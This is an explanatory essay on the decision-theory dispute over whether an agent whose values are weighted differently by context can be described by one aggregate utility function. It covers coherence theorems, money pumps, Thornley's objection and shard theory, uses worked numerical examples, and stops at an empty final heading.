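# Can one aggregate objective describe an agent whose values are weighted differently in different contexts?

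## The objection and the terms it uses

The aggregate coherence hypothesis is the claim that an agent's several values combine, now or after reflection, into one fixed objective that all its choices serve. A person may care about honesty, comfort and the welfare of friends. If the hypothesis is true of that person, a single scale of better and worse guides everything they do, or would after enough thought. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose when it cannot be sure of the results. It is now disputed in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. Some alignment theorists expect a very capable system to have one such objective, while others expect it to have many values whose strength varies with the situation.

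A short exchange on the web forum LessWrong in April 2023 covers most of the dispute. DragonGod, a pseudonymous contributor, asked whether "strong coherence" is anti-natural. Informally, a strongly coherent system has terminal goals (goals it pursues for their own sake) that never change. DragonGod defined it more precisely as decision-making that comes close to always picking the action with the highest expected value under a single fixed utility function over states. DragonGod thought that humans and animals do not work like this, and that learning systems in general probably do not either.

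One respondent disagreed, arguing that if some parts of a mind happen to work together towards a stable, achievable result while the rest get in each other's way, the cooperating parts will reach that result more efficiently than the others can hinder them. A small amount of coherence can therefore come to prevail across the whole mind.

DragonGod answered that this missed the hypothesis that values are contextual to begin with. The answer drew on shard theory, an account of how learning produces values. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that activates more strongly in situations like those in which training reinforced it. Its weight therefore varies with context, whether or not it cooperates with other shards. DragonGod concluded that, because no shard has a fixed weight, such an agent's behaviour does not aggregate into a single fixed utility function, even in the limit of reflection.

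The respondent asked whether DragonGod meant that shard theory rules coherence out, or only that coherence does not in fact emerge. A system built from contextual values might still be flexible enough to implement a coherent set of values, even if these match nothing initially labelled a "value" in the theory. That possibility casts doubt on the inference from "no fixed weights" to "no single function", and whether the inference holds depends on what the terms mean.

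### Utility functions and the theorem behind them

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, an even chance of an outcome with utility 10 or one with utility 4 has an expected utility of 7, so an agent that maximises expected utility will choose that gamble over a certain 6 but not over a certain 8. An aggregate objective is a single utility function that combines all of an agent's values.

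The usual reason for thinking that an agent has such a function is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It applies to an agent whose preferences over gambles are complete (of any two gambles, it prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). The preferences must also be continuous (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it is indifferent between B and some mixture of A and C) and independent (mixing the same third gamble into A and B in the same proportion does not change which it prefers). For any such agent, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all gambles as the agent does, and this function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

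These assumptions do not require the function to be a weighted sum of separate values. An agent can satisfy all four without having an identifiable weight for honesty. The theorem also starts from a single ranking of gambles. An agent whose ranking differs between Monday and Tuesday may satisfy the assumptions on each day and still have no single function for both days, at least if the gambles count as the same on both days.

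One argument for expecting an agent to satisfy the assumptions starts from "coherence theorems". *Why Subagents?*, an essay by John Wentworth, describes their common form, which is that a system whose behaviour does not maximise some utility function wastes resources or is open to exploitation. The standard illustration is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards even though it accepts each one. Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, reconstructed the argument that people have built on these theorems, without endorsing it. On this argument, whatever an agent cares about, it does best to assign consistent numbers to those things and maximise, so advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed, meaning that it will consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

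### An adviser with two values

Suppose an adviser values candour and kindness and must choose between a blunt answer, X, and a gentle one, Y. X scores 10 for candour and 2 for kindness, while Y scores 4 and 9. The adviser multiplies each score by a value weight, which is how much that value counts relative to the other, and adds the results. The weights for candour and kindness are 0.8 and 0.2 at the office, and 0.3 and 0.7 at a patient's bedside.

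| Option | Candour | Kindness | Total at the office | Total at the bedside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (blunt) | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| Y (gentle) | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

So the adviser picks X at the office and Y at the bedside. The room is the context, a feature of the situation that varies between choices while the options stay the same. Candour and kindness are context-dependent values because their weights change with the room.

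Could one pair of weights give both choices? Write w for the weight of candour and 1 − w for that of kindness. X wins when

10w + 2(1 − w) > 4w + 9(1 − w),

which simplifies to 13w > 7. X therefore wins only if candour's weight exceeds 7/13, about 0.54, and Y wins only if it falls below that. A single number cannot do both.

The same point is easier to see as an exchange rate, the amount of one good an agent would give up for a unit of another. Choosing X over Y gains 6 points of candour and loses 7 of kindness, so it is worth doing only for an agent that would give up more than 7/6 of a point of kindness for a point of candour. The adviser would give up as many as 4 points at the office (0.8 divided by 0.2), but less than half a point at the bedside (0.3 divided by 0.7). Only the ratio of the weights affects the choice, so they need not add up to 1.

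Replacing the weighted sum with a more complex function would not help, even if the new function made each extra point of candour count for less than the one before or treated any kindness score below 3 as a disaster. Any fixed function of the two scores assigns one number to the pair (10, 2) and one number to the pair (4, 9), so it ranks the pairs the same way in both rooms. In this example, then, DragonGod's objection applies to more than weighted sums. If the utility function can take only candour and kindness scores as input, no utility function can describe the agent.

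A function that also takes the setting as input would work. It could be a fixed rule that assigns a value to each combination of scores and setting. A defender of the single function can put this more naturally by saying that a blunt answer at a bedside and a blunt answer in an office are different outcomes, so it isn't odd to rank them differently. The definition of context requires the options to stay the same, and the defender denies that they did.

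This makes the adviser's case different from another well-known way of escaping the theorem, which is to reject the assumption that preferences are complete. DragonGod, in *All of DragonGod's Comments + Replies*, a collection of posts to LessWrong, argued that humans don't have complete preferences, and that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation without a single fixed utility function over states of the world. Another contributor, niplav, objected that incompleteness is hard to exhibit in behaviour. If an agent is offered exactly two histories of the universe and reliably takes one, its choices reveal a preference. If it chooses at random, niplav suspected, it could be exploited. Either way, the adviser has no gap in its preferences. It has a firm preference between X and Y in each room, but the two preferences conflict.

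### Activation and scope

"The value depends on the context" can refer to a value's activation (when it influences choice) or its scope (which parts of the world it is about). A parent's concern for one child may influence nearly every decision the parent makes, so it has broad activation but narrow scope. If someone thinks about famine only when a charity collector comes to the door, but then cares about every hungry person alive, that concern has narrow activation and very broad scope.

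As DragonGod used it, shard theory's claim about weights describes how strongly each shard is activated in different contexts. It doesn't specify what each shard is about. A value that strongly influences the adviser only in the office could still be about what patients hear at the bedside.

### Three claims in one dispute

The people who argue about aggregate objectives often move between claims of quite different strength:

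1. Each value has the same weight in every choice.
2. Some fixed function exists such that all the agent's choices maximise its expected value.
3. The agent pursues one objective across all contexts, so that its actions in one context serve the same end as its actions in another.

Fixed weights are the easiest of these to refute. The adviser's two choices and a line of algebra are enough, provided the scores are the same in both rooms. But an aggregate objective does not require fixed weights, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not imply them.

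The claim that some fixed function exists is almost impossible to refute without limits on what the function may take as input. If utility is defined over whole histories, including the agent's own actions, every behaviour maximises some utility function, even the behaviour of an agent caught in a money pump. In the 2023 thread, DragonGod explained how to construct such a function, by assigning positive utility to whatever the agent actually did and zero to everything else, and called such a definition useless. The definition of strong coherence specifies a function over states for this reason.

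But "states" is also ambiguous. DragonGod's replies in the thread referred to states of the agent, while another participant had at first taken the word to mean states of the world, which would allow a richer function, though still not a rich enough one in that participant's opinion. One function over states can fit both of the adviser's choices without any trickery, but only if the state includes the room, which is part of the world. So shifting weights rule out a single function only if its inputs are restricted in a way that DragonGod's reply did not spell out.

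The dispute is about more than words. In a comment under the LessWrong post *contra strong coherence*, its author wrote that maximising one utility function and following contextually activated heuristics "seem to make pretty different predictions about the future (especially in the extremes)". A function fitted to choices after the fact makes no predictions. A prediction has to state what the agent will do in a context where nobody has yet observed it, or what it will do in one context that bears on another. The claim that the agent pursues a single objective concerns these cases.

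Suppose the adviser is in the office on Monday and leaves a note telling a colleague which answer to give a patient on Tuesday. One kind of adviser writes Y because the patient will be in bed and gentleness suits a bedside, regardless of where the adviser wrote the note. This adviser has one objective with shifting weights, which depend on the situation of the person who will hear the answer.

Now suppose instead that the weights depend on which room the adviser itself is in. On Monday it is at its desk, where candour has a weight of 0.8, and it wants the note to read X. On Tuesday it visits the patient, where candour has a weight of 0.3, and it wants the note to read Y. Someone who knew this could offer the adviser a note that already reads Y, charge a small fee on Monday to change it to X, and charge another on Tuesday to change it back. The patient hears Y either way, so the adviser has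 paid twice for nothing, which makes this a small money pump. Yet a fixed function describes all its choices: look up the room the adviser is in, apply that room's weights, and choose the option with the higher total. So a fixed function can describe the choices of an agent that does not pursue one objective, if the function may take the agent's own location as an input.

The conflict requires both narrow activation and wide scope. The adviser's candour was strong only in the office, but it also concerned what the patient would hear on Tuesday. If it had concerned only what people say in offices, it would not have applied to the note, and even a weak concern for kindness would have been enough for the adviser to choose Y. Evidence that an agent's weights change with its surroundings therefore does not by itself show that the agent works against itself.

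Human beings are a hard case for the claim that an agent pursues a single objective. In a discussion preserved in the collection of DragonGod's comments, Thane Ruthenis used the term "wrapper-mind" for a general problem-solving procedure attached to a value function that never changes. Ruthenis agreed with DragonGod that people are not wrapper-minds, because they constantly switch targets. But he thought they have the machinery to act like one and can choose to do so for a while, within the limits of their willpower, when something matters enough to them. DragonGod doubted that humans have an objective function even approximately. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a person can pursue one aim single-mindedly for a year without having an objective function that covers a lifetime.

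The aggregate coherence hypothesis also includes the clause "or after reflection". An agent could lack a single objective today and still be on its way to one, a possibility the 2023 exchange reached. DragonGod had asked readers whether they would take a pill that turned them into an expected utility maximiser, and gave an emphatic no as their own answer. The respondent asked about a milder pill that made you a bit more coherent or a bit less. DragonGod would take neither, but would take pills to edit particular values, such as a desire that got in the way of values DragonGod endorsed more on reflection. The respondent thought that this edit itself pointed towards coherence, and asked how many of the value-changing pills you can imagine yourself taking would make you more coherent, how many would make you less coherent, and where you would end up after taking them one after another.

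## The case for one aggregate objective

The usual argument for a single aggregate objective starts from the observation that inconsistent preferences can lead to avoidable losses. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the example of someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They have a slice of mushroom pizza and pay a penny to swap it for pineapple. They then accept a free swap to onion and another to mushroom, which leaves them with their original slice and a penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy, here keeping the slice and the penny, does strictly better. The argument doesn't settle which topping is best, since any consistent ranking of the three would avoid the loss.

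The same reasoning applies to exchange rates. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. One option saves one life for $1 million, and another saves three lives for $100,000. If the administrator funds the first but not the second, moving the money would save more lives. So if the administrator is saving as many lives as the budget allows, an observer can describe the choices as buying lives at one consistent price, at least when each option is small compared with the budget, even if the administrator has no such price in mind.

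An agent with several values may have no common measure for them, like "lives saved", but it can still lose by making inconsistent trades. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. This is a loss however much she likes oranges, provided she prefers more apples to fewer.

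Uncertainty adds a further requirement. In an adapted version of an experiment known as the Allais paradox, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. But most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. If $0 has a utility of zero, the choice of the certain million requires

u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m).

Halving both sides gives 0.5 × u($1m) > 0.45 × u($5m), which is the opposite of the other choice.

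Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump. A coin toss decides whether the agent gets to play or gets nothing, and a switch sets the prize to either a guaranteed $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million. Before the toss, the agent has a 50% chance of getting the $1 million or a 45% chance of getting the $5 million, depending on the switch, so it pays a penny to set the switch to the $5 million gamble. If it wins the toss, the chances become 100% and 90%, and it pays another penny to set the switch back. The adviser who paid on Monday to change a note and on Tuesday to change it back made a similar mistake. In both cases the agent's situation changed between the two payments, and its ranking of the same two options changed with it.

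Yudkowsky concludes that if nobody can describe your behaviour as maximising expected utility, "you must be visibly shooting yourself in the foot". He allows that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that people may be unable to spot the remaining mistakes of a much more intelligent machine, and so would see it as coherent. He presents his examples as informal arguments that theorems supporting his conclusion ought to exist, and refers readers to published results such as Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the mathematics.

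### A money pump for the adviser

Suppose the adviser can collect tokens, each worth one point of candour or one point of kindness in a later conversation. At the office, where the weights are 0.8 for candour and 0.2 for kindness, a candour token is worth 4 kindness tokens, so the adviser would give 3 kindness tokens for one. At the bedside, where the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, the same token is worth only 3/7 of a kindness token, so the adviser would trade it away for 1.

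| Step | Candour tokens | Kindness tokens | Gain by the weights then in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | |
| Office | 1 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Bedside | 0 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Office | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Bedside | 0 | 6 | 0.4 |

Each trade looks good to the adviser at the time, but the adviser loses 2 kindness tokens each round. After four rounds the adviser has 2 kindness tokens left, too few for another round. This is a loss by either set of weights, just as Alice's trades are a loss at any relative value of apples and oranges. The adviser will accept any office price below 4 and any bedside price above 3/7, and the trader keeps the difference. An adviser who valued a candour token at 2 kindness tokens in both rooms would refuse both trades in the table.

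The pump works only if the tokens remain the same goods when the adviser moves from the office to the bedside. Suppose each candour token is valid only for office conversations, and the adviser's weights depend on where the listener will be. The token is then worth 4 kindness tokens wherever the adviser is, so the adviser won't sell it for 1 at the bedside. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives a similar case. A creature values red balls at 15 blue balls on Tuesdays and at 10 on other days. Grace sees no obvious pressure from within for it to change, because it isn't incoherent. If it buys a red ball for 14 on Tuesday and sells it for 11 on Wednesday, it is 3 blue balls poorer, but it has had a red ball on a Tuesday. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and back also ends up where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them.

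The pump also works only if the adviser doesn't foresee the next context. An adviser at the office who knows that it will sell the token at the bedside expects to lose 2 kindness tokens and gain no candour. That is a loss of 0.4 by the office weights, so it declines to buy. But an agent that foresees the pump can still spend resources on restraining itself. The adviser would still like to buy the token and keep it, and would trade up to 1 kindness token for a lock that its bedside self couldn't open.

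An agent can also lose without a swindler. Yudkowsky points out that the penny in his pizza example can stand for the time someone spends going in circles. An adviser who makes plans in one room and undoes them in the other loses time this way.

### A pressure towards coherence

Any behaviour fits some utility function, as the alignment researcher Rohin Shah has stressed, so the coherence argument might seem to rule nothing out. Grace replies that it can still make some behaviour more likely. In her view, an agent is coherent only if its behaviour fits the preferences it actually has, not just preferences an observer could invent to fit it.

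She imagines a bot that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. The bot may have wanted exactly this series of actions. But if it really wants its user to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, and weights these wants differently in different comparisons, then it is giving away money that it would prefer its user to keep, and it has a reason to change.

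Grace describes three ways such incentives could act. An agent could revise its own preferences, designers or selection processes could produce more coherent agents, and coherent agents could outcompete the rest. She focuses on self-revision and expects the other two to be similar.

Grace also guesses that an agent that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop a wish to ride a dolphin. She expects the agent to waste less once it settles. Similarly, a company that changes its chief executive every week, with each one reversing the last one's policies, gets less done than a company that sticks to any one of those policies. She therefore expects more coherent agents to pursue their goals more forcefully on average.

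It is unclear how strong this pressure is. Grace observes that humans have not become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and still make the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox. The pressure also works only if the agent or its maker can notice the inconsistency, care about it and correct it. And AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, points out that some possible entities may have no preferences that their choices could thwart, so the pressure wouldn't apply to them.

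The adviser could stop the pump in more than one way. It could adopt a single exchange rate for both rooms. Or, whichever room it is in, it could value a point of candour at 4 points of kindness in office conversations and 3/7 of a point in bedside ones. The weights would still vary with context after the second change. Grace's argument therefore gives some support to the claim that an agent will come to pursue one objective, but much less to the claim that each of its values will come to have a fixed weight.

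Outside pressure could still push an agent toward fixed weights. In a footnote, Grace considers a person who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball. The person's AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI is coherent, but together they could have done better, so the person has a reason to change the AI.

### The cooperating parts of a mind

In the 2023 LessWrong exchange, DragonGod's respondent argued, without relying on trades, that the parts of a mind that cooperate will prevail over those that work at cross purposes, so a small seed of coherence can win over the rest. The respondent added that this coherence is stable once it exists.

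A simple model shows why a small seed might be enough. Suppose an agent has ten parts. In every decision, nine of them each push one unit towards or away from some result at random, while the tenth always pushes one unit towards it. Over 100 decisions, the tenth part contributes 100 units. The other nine make 900 pushes, but these mostly cancel out, and their total will typically be within about 30 units (the square root of 900) of zero.

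This works because the other nine parts are random and the tenth pushes equally hard in every context, but DragonGod denied that shards behave that way. Suppose the tenth part is active only at the office, and one of the others is active only at the bedside, where it always pushes the opposite way. The two are now equally consistent, and the one that prevails depends on how much time the agent spends in each place. DragonGod also thought it highly unrealistic that a group of values would keep steering a mind towards one fixed goal, unless the goal was trivial.

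The respondent answered that humans have more of a conscious outer loop than other animals do, with more power over their separate drives. On this view, people are more coherent than cats mainly because of this loop, not because their drives are more capable. As evidence, the respondent said that people who publicly commit to something can ignore many of their immediate desires to do it. They can suppress any particular desire for the sake of what they value overall, even though they may be unable to say what that is.

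The respondent called this an intuition and anticipated the objection that humans are just more intelligent than cats and pursue equally fragmented goals with better strategies. Another difficulty is that the power to overrule a drive produces a single objective only if the person uses it for the same end in every context. Someone who forces themselves to be frank at work and tactful at home shows self-control in both places, but may still have no single objective.

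### Building what evolution has not produced

Even if no animal is strongly coherent, someone might build an agent that is. Several replies to *contra strong coherence* made this point. One commenter predicted that general agents that maximise expected utility would determine whether humanity survives. Evolution hasn't produced any, the commenter argued, because the shortest route to one is for a species to develop industry and computers and then build it. Humans would be the first species to get that far, so we shouldn't expect them to be such agents themselves. The commenter's narrow example was AlphaZero, a game-playing AI system that reliably wins at Go without getting distracted. A general version might take only "a clever trick or two" beyond existing machine learning. The commenter thought it would be dangerous to explain why, so readers have little basis for assessing this claim.

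Another commenter suggested wrapping a mind in a plan evaluation loop. The mind proposes plans, a fixed function scores them, and the system carries out the plan with the highest score. The mind may have any number of context-dependent values, but the same function always determines the final choice. The commenter conceded that this would be somewhat inefficient, and a very bad idea for most goals, but expected the efficiency to improve with enough determination. The mind's own values could still influence the outcome, because the function scores only the plans that the mind proposes.

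DragonGod answered that the possibility of such agents doesn't show that anyone will make them. People can program utility maximisers in simple virtual environments, but they get sophisticated intelligent systems only through search-like processes such as training, which in DragonGod's view produce contextual values. The commenter replied that people might learn to do more in a few years, or that AI systems might learn to do it for them. An agent that would never turn itself into a utility maximiser could still build one. This reply is compatible with DragonGod's account of learned values, since the commenter predicts that agents with a single objective will exist whether or not learning tends to produce them.

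### Thornley's objection

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues that the theorems usually cited for the coherence argument don't support its conclusion. The argument needs a theorem showing that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, and Thornley found that none of the cited theorems shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from assumptions about preferences and doesn't mention dominated strategies. The same is true of Leonard Savage's theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Other results, such as Cox's theorem, constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem does connect dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

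Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its wedding album. If it is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make it prefer the egg. If the extra dollar makes no difference, the agent has a "preferential gap", and its preferences are incomplete. Such gaps can show up in behaviour, contrary to what niplav suspected. An agent that likes money might choose the egg over the album, agree to swap the egg for the album, then refuse to swap back for the egg plus a dollar. The first swap shows that it didn't strictly prefer the egg, and the refusal shows that it wasn't indifferent.

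An agent with gaps can lose by trading. The agent prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, but has a gap between the album and each of them. It might swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. Its preferences don't force it to make these trades, and it can avoid the loss with a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it will then refuse the egg minus a dollar. Thornley argues that this policy blocks every money pump for completeness. The policy also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows which trades are coming, can reason backwards from them and has transitive strict preferences.

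The adviser's trades have the same structure. A is the original 10 kindness tokens, B is 7 kindness tokens plus a candour token, and A− is 8 kindness tokens. Thornley's policy would stop the pump at the bedside, since 8 kindness tokens are worse than the 10 that the adviser gave up. But the bedside weights give A− a score of 5.6 and B a score of 5.2, so the adviser prefers A− there and has no gap between the two. The policy would make it act against that current preference. The policy avoids this conflict only if the adviser's real preferences are the ones on which both sets of weights agree. Thornley's objection is therefore a better defence of agents with gaps in their preferences than of agents whose firm preferences change with the context.

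Some replies to Thornley defended completeness. One commenter found it a reasonable assumption and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system that lacks it. Another argued that no real agent has complete preferences because working them all out takes too much effort. A third asked whether Thornley's policy makes an agent's preferences effectively complete, since an agent that has turned down A for B now acts as if it preferred B to A−. Thornley agreed that this happens, but only after the agent has turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

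Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher whose 2022 book defends money-pump arguments for all four von Neumann–Morgenstern assumptions, objected to the policy itself. When the agent chooses between B and A−, A is no longer available and A− is not worse than B, so Gustafsson saw no reason for the agent to rule out A−. He also argued that a wish to avoid money pumps can't justify the policy, because completing one's preferences would also avoid them. Thornley replied that Gustafsson was discussing what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction about what advanced AI systems will do. If such systems might follow the policy, the prediction is doubtful, whether or not the policy is rational.

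Shah responded with a small theorem. Suppose a function gives the amount of money that an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If nobody can pump money out of the agent by leading it through a cycle of worlds, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted this but noted that preferences without cycles are not enough for a utility function. Shah acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness and that the agent doesn't vary over time. The adviser doesn't meet the second assumption, because what it would pay for a token depends on the room it is in. Shah and Thornley largely agreed in the end. Shah granted that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense of the term, but he didn't think that earlier writers had made a serious error by leaving an assumption unstated. He thinks the case for AI risk also needs a separate argument that AI systems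 will be goal-directed, and that there are plausible arguments of this kind.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argued that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies, the opposite of what Wentworth had earlier held. An agent might prefer B to A but have no preference between C and either of them. They argued that such an agent can fill in its missing preferences, for example through a bargain between its parts, so that it gets B more often, A less often and C equally often. Its original preferences favor that result, so it has an incentive to complete them. Wentworth and Lorell presented this argument as a sketch and listed its weaknesses, including that the agent ignores the future when it trades but considers it when deciding to change itself.

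Thornley objected in a comment that *Why Not Subagents* considers only one rule for making decisions with incomplete preferences. Under that rule, an agent turns down a trade if any of its utility functions ranks the new option below the current one. Thornley agreed that this leads to dominated strategies. But an agent with a less short-sighted rule may avoid them, and it would then lack this particular reason to complete its preferences.

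## The case for context-dependent values

While the coherence argument concerns what an agent loses by choosing inconsistently, the case for context-dependent values starts with how an agent comes to have values. Its main source is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in a 2022 essay on human values. They argue that reward builds up a person's values, which they call shards, over a lifetime.

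*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, uses friendship as an example. When you see a friend smile, your brain's reward system responds. Credit assignment, the process that links a reward to its causes, then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. It also extends those thoughts to similar situations, and the result is a friendship shard.

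### From a reflex to a plan

*Shard theory: is it true for humans?*, an essay that checks the theory against psychology and neuroscience, retells another of Pope and Turner's examples, a baby who likes juice. The baby learns that it helps to grab the juice pouch, to move around to find it, and to model where it might be.

The first of these takes very little intelligence. The baby happens to grab a pouch in front of it and tastes sugar, which its brain treats as rewarding from birth. Credit assignment strengthens whatever the brain just computed, roughly "there is a pouch in front of me, so grab it". At this stage the juice shard is hardly more than a reflex.

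Often, though, the pouch is out of reach. If the baby crawls to it and gets the juice, the same process strengthens crawling. Meanwhile the baby's brain learns to predict what it will see and hear, and so builds a model of the world in which a pouch still exists when out of sight. If the baby uses this model to guess that the pouch is in the kitchen, and finds juice there, reward strengthens that kind of thinking too. The baby can now plan a route to juice it can't see. But something like thirst or the sight of a cup still has to trigger the planning, because reward strengthened it only in situations like those.

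Pope and Turner assume that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out more or less random and learns both from reward and by predicting its own inputs. They think genes supply the reward circuits and the learning rules, but not a finished value such as obedience to adults. They also think the baby comes to want mostly juice itself, as its model of the world represents it, rather than the reward signal that shaped the shard. A juice shard can therefore cover juice anywhere in the house and still activate in only a narrow range of contexts.

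A shard does not choose an action alone, and shard theorists compare its influence to a bid. When the juice shard is active, it affects the baby's planning in whatever ways have led to juice before, for example by bringing a memory of juice to mind. A baby that also has a shard for adult company may turn from an interesting adult to a bottle and back, depending on which it has just noticed.

The essay on psychology and neuroscience found that shard theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a cue that has come with a reward. It also found that the theory does not address top-down influences, which may make value-learning in the brain less local. An influence is top-down if general beliefs or aims shape the response to a particular thing. For instance, someone who decides to give up meat after reading a book about farming may lose their appetite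 for meat dishes they have never tried. The more human values form this way, the less their strength has to depend on the situations in which reward first built them.

Critics have also pointed to twin studies, which suggest that differences in people's values are partly heritable. Shard theory can account for some of this, because genes could make sugar or company more rewarding to one baby than to another. Heritability also has more to do with where values come from than with whether their weights change with context. For example, an inherited fear of heights is still much stronger on a ladder than on the ground.

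### A formula for shifting weights

Pope and Turner did not state their theory in equations, but a simple formula captures the part that matters for aggregate objectives. Let *a* be an option and *c* the context. Each shard *i* gives the option a score, sᵢ(a). A gating function, gᵢ(c), sets the shard's weight from the context. The agent adds up the weighted scores,

V(a, c) = g₁(c) × s₁(a) + g₂(c) × s₂(a) + … + gₙ(c) × sₙ(a),

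and picks the option with the highest total. The adviser who weighed candour against kindness fits this formula with two shards, whose gates are the weights for each room. If an agent's gates never changed, V would depend only on the option, and the agent would have an aggregate objective, namely a fixed weighted sum of its values.

An agent can have many values without weighting them differently in different contexts. *AI agents have contextual utility functions*, a forum post that extends shard theory's ideas to AI systems, stresses that an agent may want a hundred things and still have one unchanging utility function. The post defines an ordinary utility function as taking only a state of the world as input, and a contextual one as taking both a state and a context.

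*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* uses numbers to represent how strongly context activates each of an agent's values, or "shards". Its example agent has one shard for eating doughnuts and another for being thin, and their strength depends on what is nearby.

| Feature of the context | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
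| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Nothing remarkable | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that eating a doughnut scores 1 on the doughnut shard and −2 on the thinness shard, while walking away scores 0 on both. With only a doughnut in the room, the doughnut and thinness shards have weights of 10 and 1, so eating totals 10 − 2 = 8 and the agent eats. Now suppose there is also a mirror, and another doughnut next door. The essay leaves open whether the strengths for different features add or multiply. If they add, the weights are 16 and 12, eating totals 16 − 24 = −8, and the agent walks away. If they multiply, the weights are 50 and 10, eating totals 50 − 20 = 30, and the agent eats. Predicting what an agent will do therefore requires knowing how its weights depend on context, not just that they do.

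Shard theory doesn't settle this either, since it doesn't specify how the planner combines the bids. Summing them is only the simplest possibility. The formula also assumes that each shard scores an option the same way in every context, which may be false of real agents.

With enough freedom in the gates, the formula could fit any behaviour. The doughnut essay therefore names two results that would disprove a particular model of this kind. One is that no consistent function from contexts to bids predicts what the agent does. The other is that the function doesn't compress the observations, for example because it just lists every situation with the agent's move.

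### The argument that strong coherence is anti-natural

DragonGod used shard theory to support a much broader claim about intelligent systems. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Sophisticated intelligent systems come from search-like processes, such as natural selection or the gradual adjustment of a neural network in training. These processes produce malleable values, not unchanging terminal goals.
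2. Systems with malleable values don't modify themselves to have unchanging goals.
3. So intelligent systems in the real world don't converge on strong coherence, even under more selection pressure or at a larger scale.

The first premise extends shard theory from reward learning to any process that builds a system by search. In *contra strong coherence*, DragonGod describes the resulting decisions as "executing computations/cognition that historically correlated with higher performance" on the measure that guided the search. The second premise rests on the idea that human values are complex and fragile, so someone who replaced theirs with one fixed function would lose most of what they now care about.

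DragonGod also concludes that ideal agency doesn't look like maximising expected utility, but this doesn't follow from the two premises alone. An agent might refuse a change that would make it more effective because it dislikes what it would then be effective at.

The word "malleable" also blurs a distinction that is clear in the formula. A value's weight can change with the context while the gating function stays the same, or the gating function itself can change as the agent learns. A heating system with one setting for day and another for night has weights that shift on a fixed schedule, which its operation never alters. An agent's values could likewise depend on context without being malleable. Similarly, one commenter on DragonGod's argument suggested that some process must determine which shards form, change or disappear in a given context, and that this process might amount to an immutable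 goal. The commenter accepted that such a system would probably not be strongly coherent by DragonGod's definition.

DragonGod's main evidence for the first premise comes from evolution. Natural selection favours whatever spreads an animal's genes. Fear helps by keeping the animal alive, play by making it explore, friendship by making it cooperate, and love by helping its young survive. Yet humans and other mammals seem to value these things for their own sake rather than as a means of spreading genes. DragonGod calls this strong evidence against the picture of agents with terminal goals, and significant evidence for shard theory's basic account.

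The evidence shows that selection for a single criterion can produce an animal that cares about many other things, but not that the weights of those things vary with context. An animal could value play, friendship and safety for their own sake at fixed exchange rates, and it would then maximise a single utility function, though not the criterion it was selected for. To fully support the first premise, DragonGod also needs evidence that the exchange rates shift, such as an animal that gives up food for play in one setting but not in another when its hunger and the dangers are the same. The lesson also may not fully carry over to AI. The essays in which Pope and Turner developed shard theory include one arguing that evolution is a bad analogy for the development of general AI.

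DragonGod doesn't claim that agents with contextual values must behave wastefully. *contra strong coherence* quotes Turner's suggestion that "utility is a measuring stick which is pragmatically useful in certain situations". In Turner's example, someone who cares about dogs and diamonds can use such a measure to plan without wasting resources that could have gone towards more of either. They may still use different measures in different contexts. On this view, avoiding waste constrains how an agent acts on its values without changing those values.

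DragonGod labelled the essay "low confidence speculation" and asked for research into which environments select for coherence, and for demonstrations of systems that become more coherent with further training.

### Does selection produce values like these?

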